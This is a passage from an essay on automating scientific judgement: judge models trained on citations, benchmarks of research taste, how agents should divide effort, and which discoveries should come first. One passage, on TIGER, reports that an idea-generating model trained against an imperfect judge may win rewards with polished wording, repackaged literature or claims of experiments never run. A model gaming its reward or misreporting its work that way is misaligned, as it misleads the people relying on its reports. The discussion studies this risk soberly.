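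A language model then learns to predict the label. It reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing and names a paper, and it does this several times for each pair. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it names the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

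If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, the model learns nothing from that pair. This training doesn't require an explanation of what makes a paper good.

Tong and colleagues tested the judge by showing it each pair of papers in both orders and counting a pair as correct only if the judge chose correctly both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. Training raised their main model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 81.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance with 1,000 test pairs.

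The judge might have learned only that certain laboratories and topics are popular. The researchers checked this with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same academic, and with 245 pairs on closely related topics. Training still improved accuracy by between 8 and 12 points. It also helped on papers from 2025, where the main model reached 83.1% accuracy. On two measures it had never trained on, the model correctly predicted which of two papers got better scores from reviewers at a machine-learning conference 88.5% of the time, and which got more attention online 86.3% of the time. The last result is a little worrying because it means the learned preference tracks publicity almost as well as it tracks expert review.

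Two features of the design limit how useful such a judge is to an autonomous research system. Abstracts usually report results, so the judge was mostly assessing finished work, which is easier than choosing what to start. The pairs also never crossed fields, so the judge was not trained to compare the value of a study of the parasite with that of a theorem about primes.

### Using the judge as a reward

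Once a judge exists, it can train a second model to propose ideas. Tong and colleagues gave this model a recent paper and had it write several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was its share of wins:

reward = wins / (number of ideas − 1)

An idea that beat three of four rivals therefore earned 0.75. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, but a panel of three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the researchers used an ordinary language model as the judge during training, the figure was 73.0%, so learning from citations accounts for only part of the improvement.

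A model that trains against an imperfect judge can also learn to score well without producing better ideas. *TIGER* (2026), which describes a system for tailoring ideas to a particular researcher, warns that such a model may earn high rewards for polished descriptions, repackaged literature or claims about experiments that never took place. The system's developers rewrite ideas in a neutral style and add separate quality checks. These steps should reduce the reward for good prose, though they can't show whether an idea would work.

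### Asking experts about proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement before any research was done. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, using questions it mostly derived from 93 proposals by human researchers. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

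Before discussing a pair of proposals, two researchers preferred the same one just 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 37% of disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal, didn't know about earlier work, found the text confusing or was unsure how well the proposal answered the question. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Only 21% came from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty.

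Overall agreement was 49% after discussion, no higher than before. Among judgments made with strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after, but fewer than a fifth of the revised comparisons were made with that much confidence. When the team also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, agreement rose to 83%, though on fewer than 20 comparisons. They built the final test from 92 pairs that passed both filters, including pairs of proposals written for different questions. They estimate that an experienced researcher would get 77% of them right.

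The filters make the answer key more reliable by leaving out cases where researchers were unsure or saw little difference, which is sensible for a test. But a research system would have to decide those cases too. The experts hardly agreed on them, much as grant reviewers struggle to rank good applications, so there is little shared judgment for a machine to learn.

Even on the filtered pairs, the models did poorly. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs, and the other models' scores were within the range expected from chance. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, up from 48% at low effort. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

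The citation judge's 82.7% is hardly comparable with the much lower scores in TASTE, because the tasks were so different. The judge compared finished papers with clearly different citation counts, while the models in TASTE compared unexecuted proposals that one model had written in much the same style.

### Choosing an experiment and choosing a question

Models have improved quickly at choosing experiments when someone else sets the goal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computing each needed to match a human expert's score. A model that needs half as much as the expert has a multiplier of two. Among leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

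When the goal is fixed, the preference label can come from measurement instead of opinion. In Foster, Al Omari and colleagues' *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), an agent has 24 hours on one graphics processor to write a program that does well on a machine-learning task. At each step, it drafts 15 possible changes. A language model compares them in a knockout tournament, using the scores of earlier attempts as evidence, and the agent runs only the winner.

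Guiding the agent with a judge raised its average score from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. When the judge could run five-minute pilot experiments before choosing, the score rose to 0.729. An agent that could try all 15 changes without using any extra time or compute and keep the best would have scored 0.748, so the judge with pilots achieved about 70% of the possible gain. With either judge, the agent reached the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours. In separate tests on pairs of programs, three leading models picked the better one between 65% and 67% of the time from reading alone. A judge that could run pilots was right 79% of the time when given five minutes for them and 84% when given four hours.

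Expert direction may add little on tasks where the problems and the tests for them are fixed in advance. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its best automated researchers beat 28 experienced people at one such task, correcting known faults in AI models, and that starting from the people's ideas did not improve the results.

Evidence on whether newer models can choose research questions is less encouraging. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five cheap experiments and ranked them. A separate agent then tried to run every experiment, regardless of rank, and three AI auditors assessed the results. Of 415 proposals, the auditors and two AI novelty judges rated 194 sound, valuable and new. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favorites more often than random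 picks would, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the experiment each model wrote down first. About 44% of the proposals appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups, and 5% opened a new direction. The newest models can therefore propose worthwhile experiments, but there is little evidence yet that they can choose well among their own proposals.

### Comparing AI proposals with what researchers did next

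Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used a whole research community as the standard. They gave AI agents the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals from it, and compared these with the papers researchers published in 2026. They measured overlap in sources by dividing the number two documents share by the number of different sources the two cite together. If two papers cite 40 sources each and share 10, the overlap is 10/70, or 14%. To compare ideas, they had a language model check whether two documents agreed on features such as the problem, motivation and approach, with more credit for rarer matches.

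The 2026 papers don't match one another closely either, so Zhong and colleagues report the agents' results as a percentage of how closely the human papers match one another. The agents reached 26% for citations and 18% for ideas. They matched people's problems and motivations far more often than their methods. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

A proposal that matches no human paper could be a bad idea or one that everybody missed. To find out which, eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. They rated expected success from 0 to 100, giving the proposals 50 and the papers 71. Proposals with no human counterpart scored 47, and those with one scored 54. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

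That conclusion is plausible but not secure. Unmatched proposals received almost the same overall ratings as matched ones (38 and 39). Reviewers correctly guessed that a proposal came from AI 86% of the time, which may have affected their scores. They might also underrate an idea that everybody has overlooked. The agents also ran on smaller or cheaper models than the leading ones of late 2026.

Resembling human research was a poor sign of quality. Llama 4 Scout, a model from 2025, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, yet reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution. The reviewers saw only about 16 proposals from each model, so the ranking is uncertain. Vagueness may partly explain Llama 4 Scout's many matches, because a broad proposal overlaps with more papers. In Li,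 Tang and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), an older model that made broader forecasts also scored higher than GPT-4.1, though the researchers could not tell how much the breadth helped.

### Predictions that change what happens

Khosrowi makes a deeper objection in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*. Pursuitworthiness is whether an idea deserves to be investigated, not whether it is true. Developers usually show that their systems can recognise it by testing how well they predict past research. But once people use a system, its predictions will influence the research it is trying to predict, as when a forecast that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money.

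Khosrowi distinguishes five effects that such a system could have on research.

| Effect | Is the research worth doing? | Would people do it without the system? | What happens with the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Either | Yes | They do it sooner |
| Expansion | Yes | No | They do it |
| Misdirection | No | No | They do it |
| Foreclosure | Yes | Yes | They don't do it |
| Prevention | No | Yes | They don't do it |

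Accuracy on past papers is mainly evidence about acceleration, because people did that research without the system. It provides little evidence about expansion or misdirection. Foreclosure would be especially hard to notice, because foreclosed research produces no papers.

Accuracy after deployment is even harder to interpret. Suppose a judge picks ten of a hundred equally good ideas at random, and a funder pays for only those ten. A few years later, all the papers and citations will come from the judge's picks, so its predictions will look perfect. If the developers then train the judge's next version on those papers, it will learn to repeat the random choice. A good judge could also look inaccurate if researchers avoided its recommendations to escape competition.

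Randomised experiments could separate some of these effects. A funder could show the judge's recommendations to a random half of its applicants and compare what the two groups went on to study. This would measure how much the judge changed research. Finding out whether the change was an improvement would require some other measure of worth, as it would in the proposed trial of funding lotteries.

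### Likely to be studied and worth studying

Khosrowi also objects to treating predictions as recommendations. Whether researchers will connect two ideas depends partly on whether the connection is promising, but also on who has funding, who knows whom, and which work is visible. A system that predicts well has to account for all of this, so it may recommend a project because well-connected institutions were going to do it anyway. Khosrowi calls this a naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of treating what usually happens as if it were good.

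Tong and colleagues' controls deal with part of the problem. Comparing papers linked to the same academic removes much of the advantage of a famous name, but not the effects of fashion or of funding that makes some subjects crowded and therefore well cited. Their judge's reasoning can also rely on factors that help predict citations but are weak reasons to do the research. In one published example, it correctly chose a paper about a training algorithm over one about generating data, after weighing publication dates, "citation momentum" and how long each topic was likely to last.

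Language models may be able to tell prediction and recommendation apart to some degree. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave eight models a summary of a project and asked which of two directions it should take next. One direction came from the project's authors and the other from a similar paper. The models saw each pair in both orders. They chose the authors' direction both times for 45% to 68% of the pairs, and the other direction both times for 15% to 36%. People in a small pilot chose the authors' direction 61% of the time, though they saw each pair in only one order.

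Trehan and Chopra then took the cases where models had consistently disagreed with the authors and asked the models to predict which direction the authors would choose. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 switched to the authors' choice more often after this rewording than after any other. But at least two-thirds of the disagreements remained across all the models. Some of the models' apparent recommendations may therefore have been failed predictions, and others real differences in preference. The experiment can't show whose preference was better.

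Training on published research could make a system conservative. Published papers leave out failed and abandoned projects, and work described in unfamiliar terms may attract few citations. If many researchers followed the same few systems, they could also end up studying a narrower range of topics.

### Learning from neglected work

The best reply is that developers can choose different examples. Suppose one paper receives 200 citations in its first five years and then almost none, while another receives five in its first ten years and 2,000 in the next twenty. A judge trained on early citations would learn to prefer the first paper, but one trained on the later counts, and shown only what was known at publication, would learn to prefer the second. With enough such cases, it might learn to notice what researchers tend to miss. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can undervalue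 papers like the second and suggest modelling how citations develop over time.

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use hindsight in training with two models. The first is given what happened after a proposal and uses it to correct the written rules that the second follows. The second is given only the proposal and what was known at the time. In one test on pairs of proposals, adding hindsight to this procedure raised accuracy from 53% to 67%. Accuracy was measured against the answers of a panel of AI judges that also had the later evidence, so the result shows that hindsight can be passed on to the second model but doesn't establish that the panel was right.

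A system can also search directly for work that people would miss. Khosrowi describes a system by Sourati and Evans for materials science and medicine that uses records of who has worked with whom to find combinations researchers are unlikely to consider. Sourati and Evans report that these "alien" suggestions outperformed published discoveries. Khosrowi rightly replies that being overlooked doesn't make an idea good. In materials science, though, a laboratory can measure whether a compound has the desired property, so the system's suggestions can be checked without relying on researchers' past choices.

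Training on late-recognised work still leaves out research that nobody did or noticed. An autonomous research system could fill part of this gap by running a random sample of the ideas its judge had ranked low. If they turned out as well as the ideas it ranked high, the judge would be changing which research gets done without improving the results. Kanke's study shows that this is practical for small computing experiments with a limit of 45 minutes each. It would be far too slow and expensive for five-year drug trials.

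### When the old reasons have gone

Better training examples don't stop a model from ranking research highly after its purpose is outdated. Cancer papers collect citations partly because governments pay many people to work on cancer, which they do because patients need treatment. If nearly all cancers became curable, a model trained on today's citations would probably still rank such papers highly, because it would have learned which papers people valued but not that they valued them because of the disease.

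Some of the judgment a system learns from researchers should still apply when a disease has almost disappeared, because whether a method is sound, or a result would help neighbouring fields, doesn't depend on the number of patients. In TASTE, expectations about facts accounted for about as many disagreements as differences over importance, novelty and tractability did. A system can correct its expectations by running pilots, as Foster and colleagues' system did, but pilots can't correct the weight the system gives to curing a disease that has almost disappeared.

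Pure mathematics is the most favorable case, since it has never relied much on demand or need. It is also where Tong and colleagues' main model was most accurate, at 89.7%. It is less clear how well judgment learned in one setting carries over to another. Training the same model only on computer science raised its accuracy in mathematics by 3.4 points, compared with 9.8 when training covered all fields. An older model of similar size gained about 13 points either way.

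The test on papers from 2025 doesn't settle this, because the reasons for doing research hardly changed in a year. A harder test would be to train a judge only on papers published before a major change in what governments wanted from science, such as the end of the Cold War, and see which of its preferences still held ten years later.

A system could instead keep asking living researchers what they now find worthwhile. Fan and colleagues adapted a shared judge model to seven quantum researchers using 15 comparisons from each, few enough to collect again whenever circumstances change. Two people in their research made opposite choices between the same proposals, so the answer would depend on whom the system asked. The personal comparisons also raised a confidence-weighted accuracy score only from 0.680 to 0.693. Most of the system's judgment still came from the shared model, which would still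 reflect the old priorities.

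## How should effort be spread over many lines of research?

Even with a perfect ranking of research ideas, a system with many agents would still have to decide how many to put on the best idea and how many, if any, on the second best. Putting them all on the best one is often a mistake, because the sixtieth agent on a project usually adds much less than the first, and the idea may turn out to be unworkable.

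### Sixty teams and two approaches

Suppose that 60 teams are trying to stop the parasitic infection from the earlier example, and that each can work on either a drug or a vaccine (the numbers are invented). There is a 60% chance that a drug is possible at all. If it is, each team working on it has a 10% chance of finding it, regardless of what the other teams do. A vaccine has a 40% chance of being possible, and each team working on it then has a 5% chance of finding it. With n teams on the drug and m on the vaccine, the chances of finding each are

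D = 0.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

V = 0.4 × (1 − 0.95ᵐ)

If success with one doesn't depend on success with the other, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − D)(1 − V)

| Teams on the drug | Teams on the vaccine | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60% |
| 45 | 15 | 68% |
| 30 | 30 | 71% |
| 15 | 45 | 67% |
| 0 | 60 | 38% |

The best way to divide the 60 teams is to put 30 on the drug and 30 on the vaccine. A system that funded only the more promising project would put all 60 on the drug, because it is more likely to be possible and easier to find. But the first 30 teams have a 57% chance of finding a drug, and another 30 would raise this by only about two percentage points. If those 30 worked on the vaccine instead, they would have a 31% chance of finding one.

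The system wouldn't need exact estimates to do well, since putting 45 teams on the drug is only about three points worse than putting 30 on it. The total number of teams matters more. With 18 or fewer, all of them should work on the drug.

Splitting the teams between the drug and the vaccine makes sense because a drug might be impossible. If a drug were certain to be possible, all 60 teams should look for it, because each extra team would remove a tenth of the remaining chance of failure, while an extra vaccine team would remove at most a fiftieth. So a single score for each proposal, like the ones that citation judges produce, isn't enough to divide effort well. The system also needs separate estimates of whether an approach can work and how much each extra team would add.

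### Scientists who want the prize

Human scientists mostly choose their own projects, so nobody can impose the best split of effort. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists looking for the structure of a very important molecule. They could study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agreed that X-rays gave an individual chemist the better chance, so they all used them. Only model-building could have worked, so they have still not found the structure.

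Kitcher argued that less noble motives could have helped. Suppose all 60 teams are looking for the drug, and whoever succeeds wins a prize. Each team has about a 1% chance of winning, but a team that switched to the vaccine would have a 2% chance. Others would follow until no team could gain by switching, leaving 43 on the drug and 17 on the vaccine. (Like Kitcher's, this calculation of each team's chances ignores the possibility that both approaches succeed.) The chance of at least one success is then 69%, close to the best possible 71%, even though no team was trying to help the others.

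In science, most of the credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) explains this custom as a way to divide effort among research programmes. Society usually gains little when a second person makes the same discovery, so it makes sense to reward only the first.

This system has weaknesses. If a vaccine had no chance until ten teams were working on it, the first team to switch would gain nothing, and all 60 might stay with the drug. Kitcher's remedy was laboratory directors who could move many people at once. Repeating a discovery is worth more if the first result may be wrong, but the philosopher Felipe Romero (2017) argues that rewarding only the first discoverer systematically discourages scientists from checking one another's findings.

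In practice, scientists' incentives don't seem to spread their effort widely enough. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, 2015) modelled biomedical knowledge as a network that experiments gradually uncover. Using millions of articles published over 30 years, they found that scientists made conservative choices, mostly building on what they knew about already important molecules. This suited careers that depend on steady output but was inefficient for science as a whole. In their simulations, taking more risks and publishing failed experiments sped up discovery.

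James Evans, one of Rzhetsky's co-authors, thinks fast communication contributes to the problem. He writes in *A crowded frontier* that new results now circulate so quickly that scientists crowd around the same advances and think of the same combinations of ideas. AI may add to the crowding. Hao and colleagues (2026) found that scientists who use AI produce more, while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics.

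### What copies of one model would do

Copies of one AI model share the same training and much the same judgment, so with the same information they will tend to pick the same project, like the chemists who all chose X-rays. They have no careers to advance, so a prize would not spread them across projects unless developers trained them to want one. Losing demand and need signals would remove another source of variety. In the earlier example, the drug company and the health ministry chose different projects because they followed different signals.

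Developers could instruct agents to choose whatever most improves the whole community's chance of success, or have a coordinating program assign the work, which wasn't possible for Kitcher's chemists. Kitcher considered scientists who each choose this way, and called this an altruistic ideal, different from the usual idea of a rational individual. In the example, agents with this instruction would keep moving to the vaccine until 30 of the 60 teams were working on it, whereas the prize-seekers stopped at 17. If a vaccine needed ten teams to have any chance, the coordinating program could move ten at once.

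Assigning the work does not correct a mistake that all the copies share. Suppose they wrongly believe there is only a 2% chance that a vaccine is possible. The calculation would still put eight teams on it, because extra drug teams add so little. The true chance of at least one success would then be 65%. But no calculation would assign anyone to an approach that none of the copies had thought of. Cang's agents missed the peak for much the same reason.

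### Why twice as many researchers may not learn twice as much

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress. Once one team has designed an algorithm, everyone can use it, so a second team that designs the same one adds almost nothing.

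Standard economic models allow for some of this. They let each doubling of researchers speed up progress by less than double, but they still assume that enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone liked. Trammell proposes a ceiling instead:

effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, the amount that current tools can use in parallel)

The ceiling exists partly because some steps have to wait for others. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Better tools can raise the ceiling. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once.

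Coordination affects how many ideas get tested, too. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas and each agent picks one at random, without knowing the others' choices. A hundred agents would test about 63 different ideas, and 200 would test about 87, so doubling the agents yields only 37% more ideas. If 100 agents could see which ideas were taken and avoid them, they would test all 100. If the agents were copies that all favoured the same ten ideas, they would test at most ten, however many agents there were.

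Current AI research shows signs of this limit. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* quotes Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They estimated that by March 2026 an agent could improve a leading algorithm by about as much as a week of skilled human work. But running the agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth of improvement, because it could find only the easier improvements.

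Trammell still expects automated research to speed up technology greatly. New copies of a model can start with everything earlier copies had learned, and can share code and records without years of training. He also expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. At present, though, he thinks the copies' shared biases are a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

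Nobody has properly measured how many agents can work on one problem before extra agents mostly repeat the others' work. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. This would also show how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

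### Exploring without a map

The drug and vaccine example assumed that somebody had already listed the approaches and estimated their chances. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) asked how scientists should explore a field when they know neither. They simulated scientists moving around a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square stood for a way of investigating a topic, and its height stood for how significant the things a scientist would learn there were. Most of the grid was flat and worthless, but it had two hills.

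Some of the simulated scientists were followers, who moved towards the best nearby squares that others had already visited. Others were mavericks, who preferred squares that nobody had visited. After 1,000 rounds, 400 followers had explored 17% of the hills' area, whereas 400 mavericks explored 90% in 200 rounds. When ten mavericks were added to the 400 followers, the whole group explored 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks help followers get unstuck, and that a few mavericks among many followers would be the best mixture if maverick research costs more.

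Much of this result came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found in the code that most followers moved endlessly back and forth between two squares. On flat ground, a comparison group, who climbed hills without regard to others, stood still 98% of the time. With the errors corrected, 100 of these independent scientists explored 67% of the hills in 200 rounds, compared with 37% for mavericks and 23% for followers. Adding mavericks no longer helped the followers.

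Alexander and colleagues also tried a group in which everyone steered away from any colleague who came too close. With 100 scientists, this group typically found both peaks in 37 rounds, compared with 41 for the independent scientists and 54 for the mavericks. Its members had a small advantage because they occasionally guessed the direction of a peak. Still, the result suggests that identical agents, such as copies of one model, can spread out well if they keep track of one another.

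A mixture of explorers and followers may still be useful. In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, Thoma argues that Weisberg and Muldoon's followers were unrealistic because they spent so much time repeating work they could have read about. In her model, followers avoid this, and mixed groups do better as long as scientists can change topics fairly easily and know about work unlike their own. AI agents may well meet both conditions more easily than people.

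Copying other agents' successes may help in some fields and not in others. Alexander and colleagues modeled a scientist's approach as a series of yes-or-no choices, with the value of each choice depending on some of the others. When those values were random, copying other people's improvements made almost no difference to the final result, because a change that helped one scientist might not suit another's approach. When the values followed a regular pattern, copying sped up progress, in one case cutting the number of steps from about 995 to about 253. A research system usually won't know in advance which kind of field it is in, so it is hard to say whether its agents should copy one another.

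All of these models take the significance of each discovery as given.

### Learning which programmes work

A system can improve its estimates by trying different programmes and recording the results. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. A gambler who plays only the machine with the best record so far may miss a better one, but one who plays them all equally wastes money on the bad ones. A bandit rule balances these two risks, as does AutoDiscovery's score for choosing between branches.

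Another bandit rule, Thompson sampling, chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best. Suppose that 6 of 10 studies in one programme answered their question, and that nobody has tried a second programme. If the system initially treated all success rates as equally likely for both programmes, there is a 42% chance that the second programme's rate is higher, so the system gives it the next study with that probability. If the second programme's first two studies fail, this probability falls to 10%, and after four failures it is 3%, but it never reaches zero.

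The randomness is especially useful for copies of one model. If 60 copies with the same information used a rule without randomness, they would all choose the same programme. With Thompson sampling, about 25 would start on the untried one, even if they could not communicate.

Bandit rules work best when results arrive soon enough to guide the next choice. They also need a measure of success. A system that simply counted answered questions would learn to choose easy ones.

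### Rules for a group of agents

These findings support reserving a share of effort for approaches that the system currently ranks low. None of the models gives a general figure for the size of this share, but a rough estimate can be much better than reserving nothing. In the drug and vaccine example, putting anywhere from 15 to 45 of the 60 teams on the vaccine gives a chance of success above 66%, compared with 60% if nobody works on it. The system could fill the reserved places by lottery, as some funders do, so that it doesn't choose the same favourites again.

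A developer should also use different models, or at least give copies different starting points. Some copies could read a different part of the literature or begin by assuming that the leading theory is wrong. It may also help to keep groups apart for a while. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 data science competitions and controlled who could communicate with whom. Groups with less efficient communication networks consistently found better solutions. One possible explanation, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), is that when a misleading idea spreads quickly, everyone may start working on it and stop looking for something better.

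However, Wu and O'Connor (2021), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that mechanisms that keep scientists' approaches varied, such as this separation, can also stop a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. The groups should therefore eventually compare results, and the system should then move most of its effort to whatever has clearly succeeded.

A shared registry of questions and failures would reduce repetition, which is already a problem in autonomous runs. An agent would record a question before starting on it and report the outcome even if the experiment failed. In the earlier calculation, letting 100 agents see which ideas were taken raised the number of ideas they tested from 63 to 100, a larger gain than from doubling the number of agents. Brackbill and Centola's result suggests more caution about sharing promising solutions. A compromise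 would be to share questions and failures immediately but wait before showing one group's best solution to the others. This is worth testing against sharing everything immediately.

A registry could also preserve mistakes. Alexander and colleagues point out that if the first scientist to visit a peak wrongly reports that nothing is there, mavericks may avoid it for a very long time. The system should therefore have agents repeat some recorded failures, which human scientists get little credit for doing. If an experiment misses a real effect 20% of the time, two independent experiments will both miss it only 4% of the time. Two copies of the same model might make the same mistake, so a different model, preferably using a different method, should do the second experiment.

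## Which discoveries should come first, and which should wait?

Dividing agents among projects doesn't settle which results should come first. Suppose AI-run biology will find both a way to make a deadly new virus and a vaccine against it within ten years. Each year in which people can make the virus but not the vaccine carries a 1% chance of an attack that kills 100 million people (these numbers are invented). If the virus comes in year 4 and the vaccine in year 9, the world is unprotected for five years. The chance of an attack is about 4.9%, so the expected number of deaths is 4.9 million. If the vaccine comes first, the expected number is zero, even though people know the same things by year ten in both cases.

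Bringing the vaccine forward from year 9 to year 8 would save almost a million lives on average. A system that scored each discovery separately would miss this gain, because the vaccine's value depends on when the virus arrives.

### Bostrom's principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in 2002. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reproduces the original passage. Bostrom thought that people probably couldn't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, because bans are imperfect, and with something like a self-replicating machine, a single violation could be fatal. But he thought people could affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps their order. He proposed slowing down the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

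Bostrom added in a 2014 book, quoted in *Differential technological development*, that it matters who develops a technology and in what context. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, apply the principle to a whole portfolio of technologies that affect one risk. A funder could advance a direct defence, a safety feature, or a substitute that makes the risky technology unnecessary, as low-emission energy does for fossil fuels. *Differential progress* extends the principle to all kinds of progress, which could include a new treaty.

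### When faster science does harm

Economist Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023) is the most detailed attempt to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers. It calculates whether people would be better off if science stopped for a year. It considers one danger, that advances in biology will let small groups make engineered viruses. Once they can, everyone faces an extra annual risk of death, d. Pausing science delays the danger by a year, but people eventually lose a year's worth of gains in income and health.

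His simplest version has a parent who cares equally about a child, born just as the danger begins, and a future grandchild. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so an extra year of danger costs 2d lifetimes. Only the grandchild benefits from the extra science, because discoveries take decades to spread. Clancy estimates that higher income adds 0.125% to the value of the grandchild's life and that better health adds 0.261%. The year of science is therefore worth having if

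2d < 0.125% + 0.261%

The table gives the costs and benefits as shares of the value of one lifetime.

| Added annual risk of death (d) | Cost | Benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.386% | +0.186% |
| 0.193% | 0.386% | 0.386% | 0 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.386% | −0.214% |

The sign changes at a risk of about 0.2% a year. A risk of 0.3% would mean more than twice as many deaths every year as covid-19 caused in 2021.

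The full model covers everyone alive now and later. It assumes that science takes 74 years on average to benefit people around the world, and that each year there is a 2% chance of a change so large that past trends are no longer a useful guide. Faster science becomes harmful on balance if it adds more than 0.13% or 0.15% to annual risk, depending on how Clancy models health. He estimated the actual risk from a tournament in which superforecasters, who have good records on short-term questions, debated with biosecurity specialists. The superforecasters' answers imply an added risk of 0.0021% a year, and the specialists' answers imply 0.0385%. Both are far below the break-even point, so if engineered viruses could kill many people but never end civilisation, faster science would be clearly worthwhile.

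The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. In the version of the model with more realistic health gains, Clancy's figures imply that a year of science is worth about 11 days of the whole world's present welfare, or 8 days if the specialists are right about the danger. But an extra year of danger risks the entire long-run future, which we can suppose is worth 1,000 years of present welfare.

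| Whose forecast | Annual risk of extinction | Benefit of a year of science | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 11 days | 0.6 days |
| Specialists | 0.023% | 8 days | 83 days |

With the specialists' forecast, science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than about 95 years of present welfare, but with the superforecasters' forecast that threshold is about 19,000 years. The result therefore depends mostly on the risk of extinction and the value of the future, and there is little evidence about either. Only 14 specialists took part, and the forecasts predate the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, which could have changed both the danger and the defences.

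Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave lower risk estimates. He adds that the necessary biology may already be public, in which case pausing science would not help. Faster science might also end the danger sooner by producing defences. Given all this, he puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6%. He concedes that the losses in that 6% of cases could outweigh the gains in the rest. He recommends working on faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

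Most of Clancy's model treats science as a single stream, so it deals with speed rather than order, but one result helps with choosing an order. If the danger has a 2% chance of ending each year, it lasts about 50 years on average, and starting it a year early adds about 2% to the total risk of extinction. Research that brings the danger forward by a year therefore has to cut the annual risk by about 2% to compensate. Clancy assumes that a year of better science would cut it by only 0.26%, so average research fails this test, but a programme aimed at defences might pass.

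### Why order matters more as research gets cheaper

Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, argues in *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* that as research becomes easier, the main question changes from what people can build to what they should build first. Suppose one project is worth 100 units and takes 50 team-years, while another is worth 10 units and takes 2. The second yields more per team-year, 5 units against 2. If automation cuts the first project to 2 team-years and the second to 1, the first yields 50 units per team-year and the second 10. The first project was always more important, but before automation its difficulty was a good reason to postpone it.

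Drexler's argument works only if automation narrows the differences in difficulty between projects. If it made every project ten times easier, their ranking would stay the same. The differences between fields may even widen. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than particle physics or drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. Drexler's argument is therefore more convincing for choices within AI software, his main subject, than for a choice between mathematics and medicine.

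MacAskill and Moorhouse think order also matters because people will have less time to react. They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If the developments of 1925 to 2025 had happened that fast, only about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and people would still have thought and negotiated at their usual speed.

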